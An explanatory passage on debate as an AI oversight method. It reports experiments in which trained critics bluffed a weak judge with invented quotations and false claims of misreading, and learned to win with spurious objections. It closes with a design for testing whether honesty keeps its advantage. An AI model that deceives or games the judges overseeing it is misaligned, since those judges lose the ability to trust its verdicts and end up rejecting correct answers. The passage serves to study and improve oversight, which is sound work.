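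They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under fifty words. The critic often bluffed against this judge, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, even though the replies used capital letters and accusations. Replies may therefore help more when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to exploit it than they did in the experiments without training.

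In another test, the researchers did use the correct answers in training, to decide the critic's reward. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An honest critic may therefore know whether a solution is right and still fail to convince the judge.

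### What happens as debaters become more persuasive

If the same model argues both sides, training makes both the honest and the dishonest debater more skilful. The judge's accuracy rises only if the extra skill helps the honest debater more.

The Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, can roughly illustrate this. An advantage of 288 points means winning 84 per cent of the time. Suppose the honest debater has that advantage when both debaters are equally skilled. If training adds 100 points to both sides, the honest debater still wins 84 per cent of debates. If it adds 100 points only to the dishonest side, the honest debater's win rate falls to 75 per cent, and if it adds 288, the rate falls to 50 per cent.

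Most of the evidence suggests that debate favours honesty on average. Khan and colleagues found that choosing more persuasive arguments for both sides made judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, describes a 2024 experiment with a single adviser, in which stronger advisers won more agreement from judges but made them less accurate. Having an opponent seems to make some of the extra persuasiveness help judges reach the truth.

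The early evidence from training was less clear. The talk on the New York University experiments also described debaters based on Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. After training, they gained about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an untrained version about 64 per cent of the time. The speaker reported that the judge, another version of Claude 2, also became more accurate. But the 2024 paper on self-play says that earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved accuracy.

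The results also depend on which role gains the most. Kenton and colleagues describe another experiment in which the proposer's answers improved during training while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. This might be acceptable to a developer who wants only better answers, but not to a judge who relies on the verdict, because she will reject more and more correct answers.

These results are averages, so honesty may not keep its advantage on the questions where it was weakest. None of these researchers trained AI debaters at length against the human judges they had to convince. Khan and colleagues chose among arguments a model had already written, and Liu and colleagues told a model which tactics to use, but training can find arguments that neither method would produce.

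### How to test for soundness

A direct test would have to measure honesty's success on each question, against debaters that had trained to beat these particular judges.

Researchers would start with questions that have known answers but that the judges can't settle alone. A separate team trying to make debate fail would choose some of the questions. Researchers would then train both sides on the verdicts of one group of judges and test them with another group. Each question would need many debates, with the honest side speaking first in half of them.

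Part of this design already exists. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has a model argue for the right answer and then for a wrong answer to the same question, and compares the two scores to measure how much honesty helps the model. But the judge is a language model, the questions are school mathematics, and the debaters have no special training.

With human judges, the test would require many verdicts. If honesty's true win rate on a question is 60 per cent, researchers need about 150 independent verdicts for an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual 5 per cent level, that it wins more than half the time. At 55 per cent, they need about 600. A hundred questions could therefore take 15,000 to 60,000 verdicts. Liu and colleagues planned for five judges per rewritten debate and twenty per original one, which was enough for an overall average but far too few to test each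 question.

Small samples would also produce false alarms. Suppose each judge has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the honest side on every one of a hundred questions, and twenty people judge each question. By chance alone, fewer than half the judges would choose the honest side on about 13 of the questions. The researchers would have to repeat the apparent failures with new judges and count only those that recur.

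The researchers would then continue the training and run the whole test again. If the honest debater's lowest success rate stayed well above one half as the debaters improved, that would be much better evidence of soundness than a higher average. If it kept falling, the researchers could estimate how much more training it would take before lying became a winning strategy. All the test questions would still have known answers, so developers would have to assume that judges are no easier to mislead on questions nobody can check.
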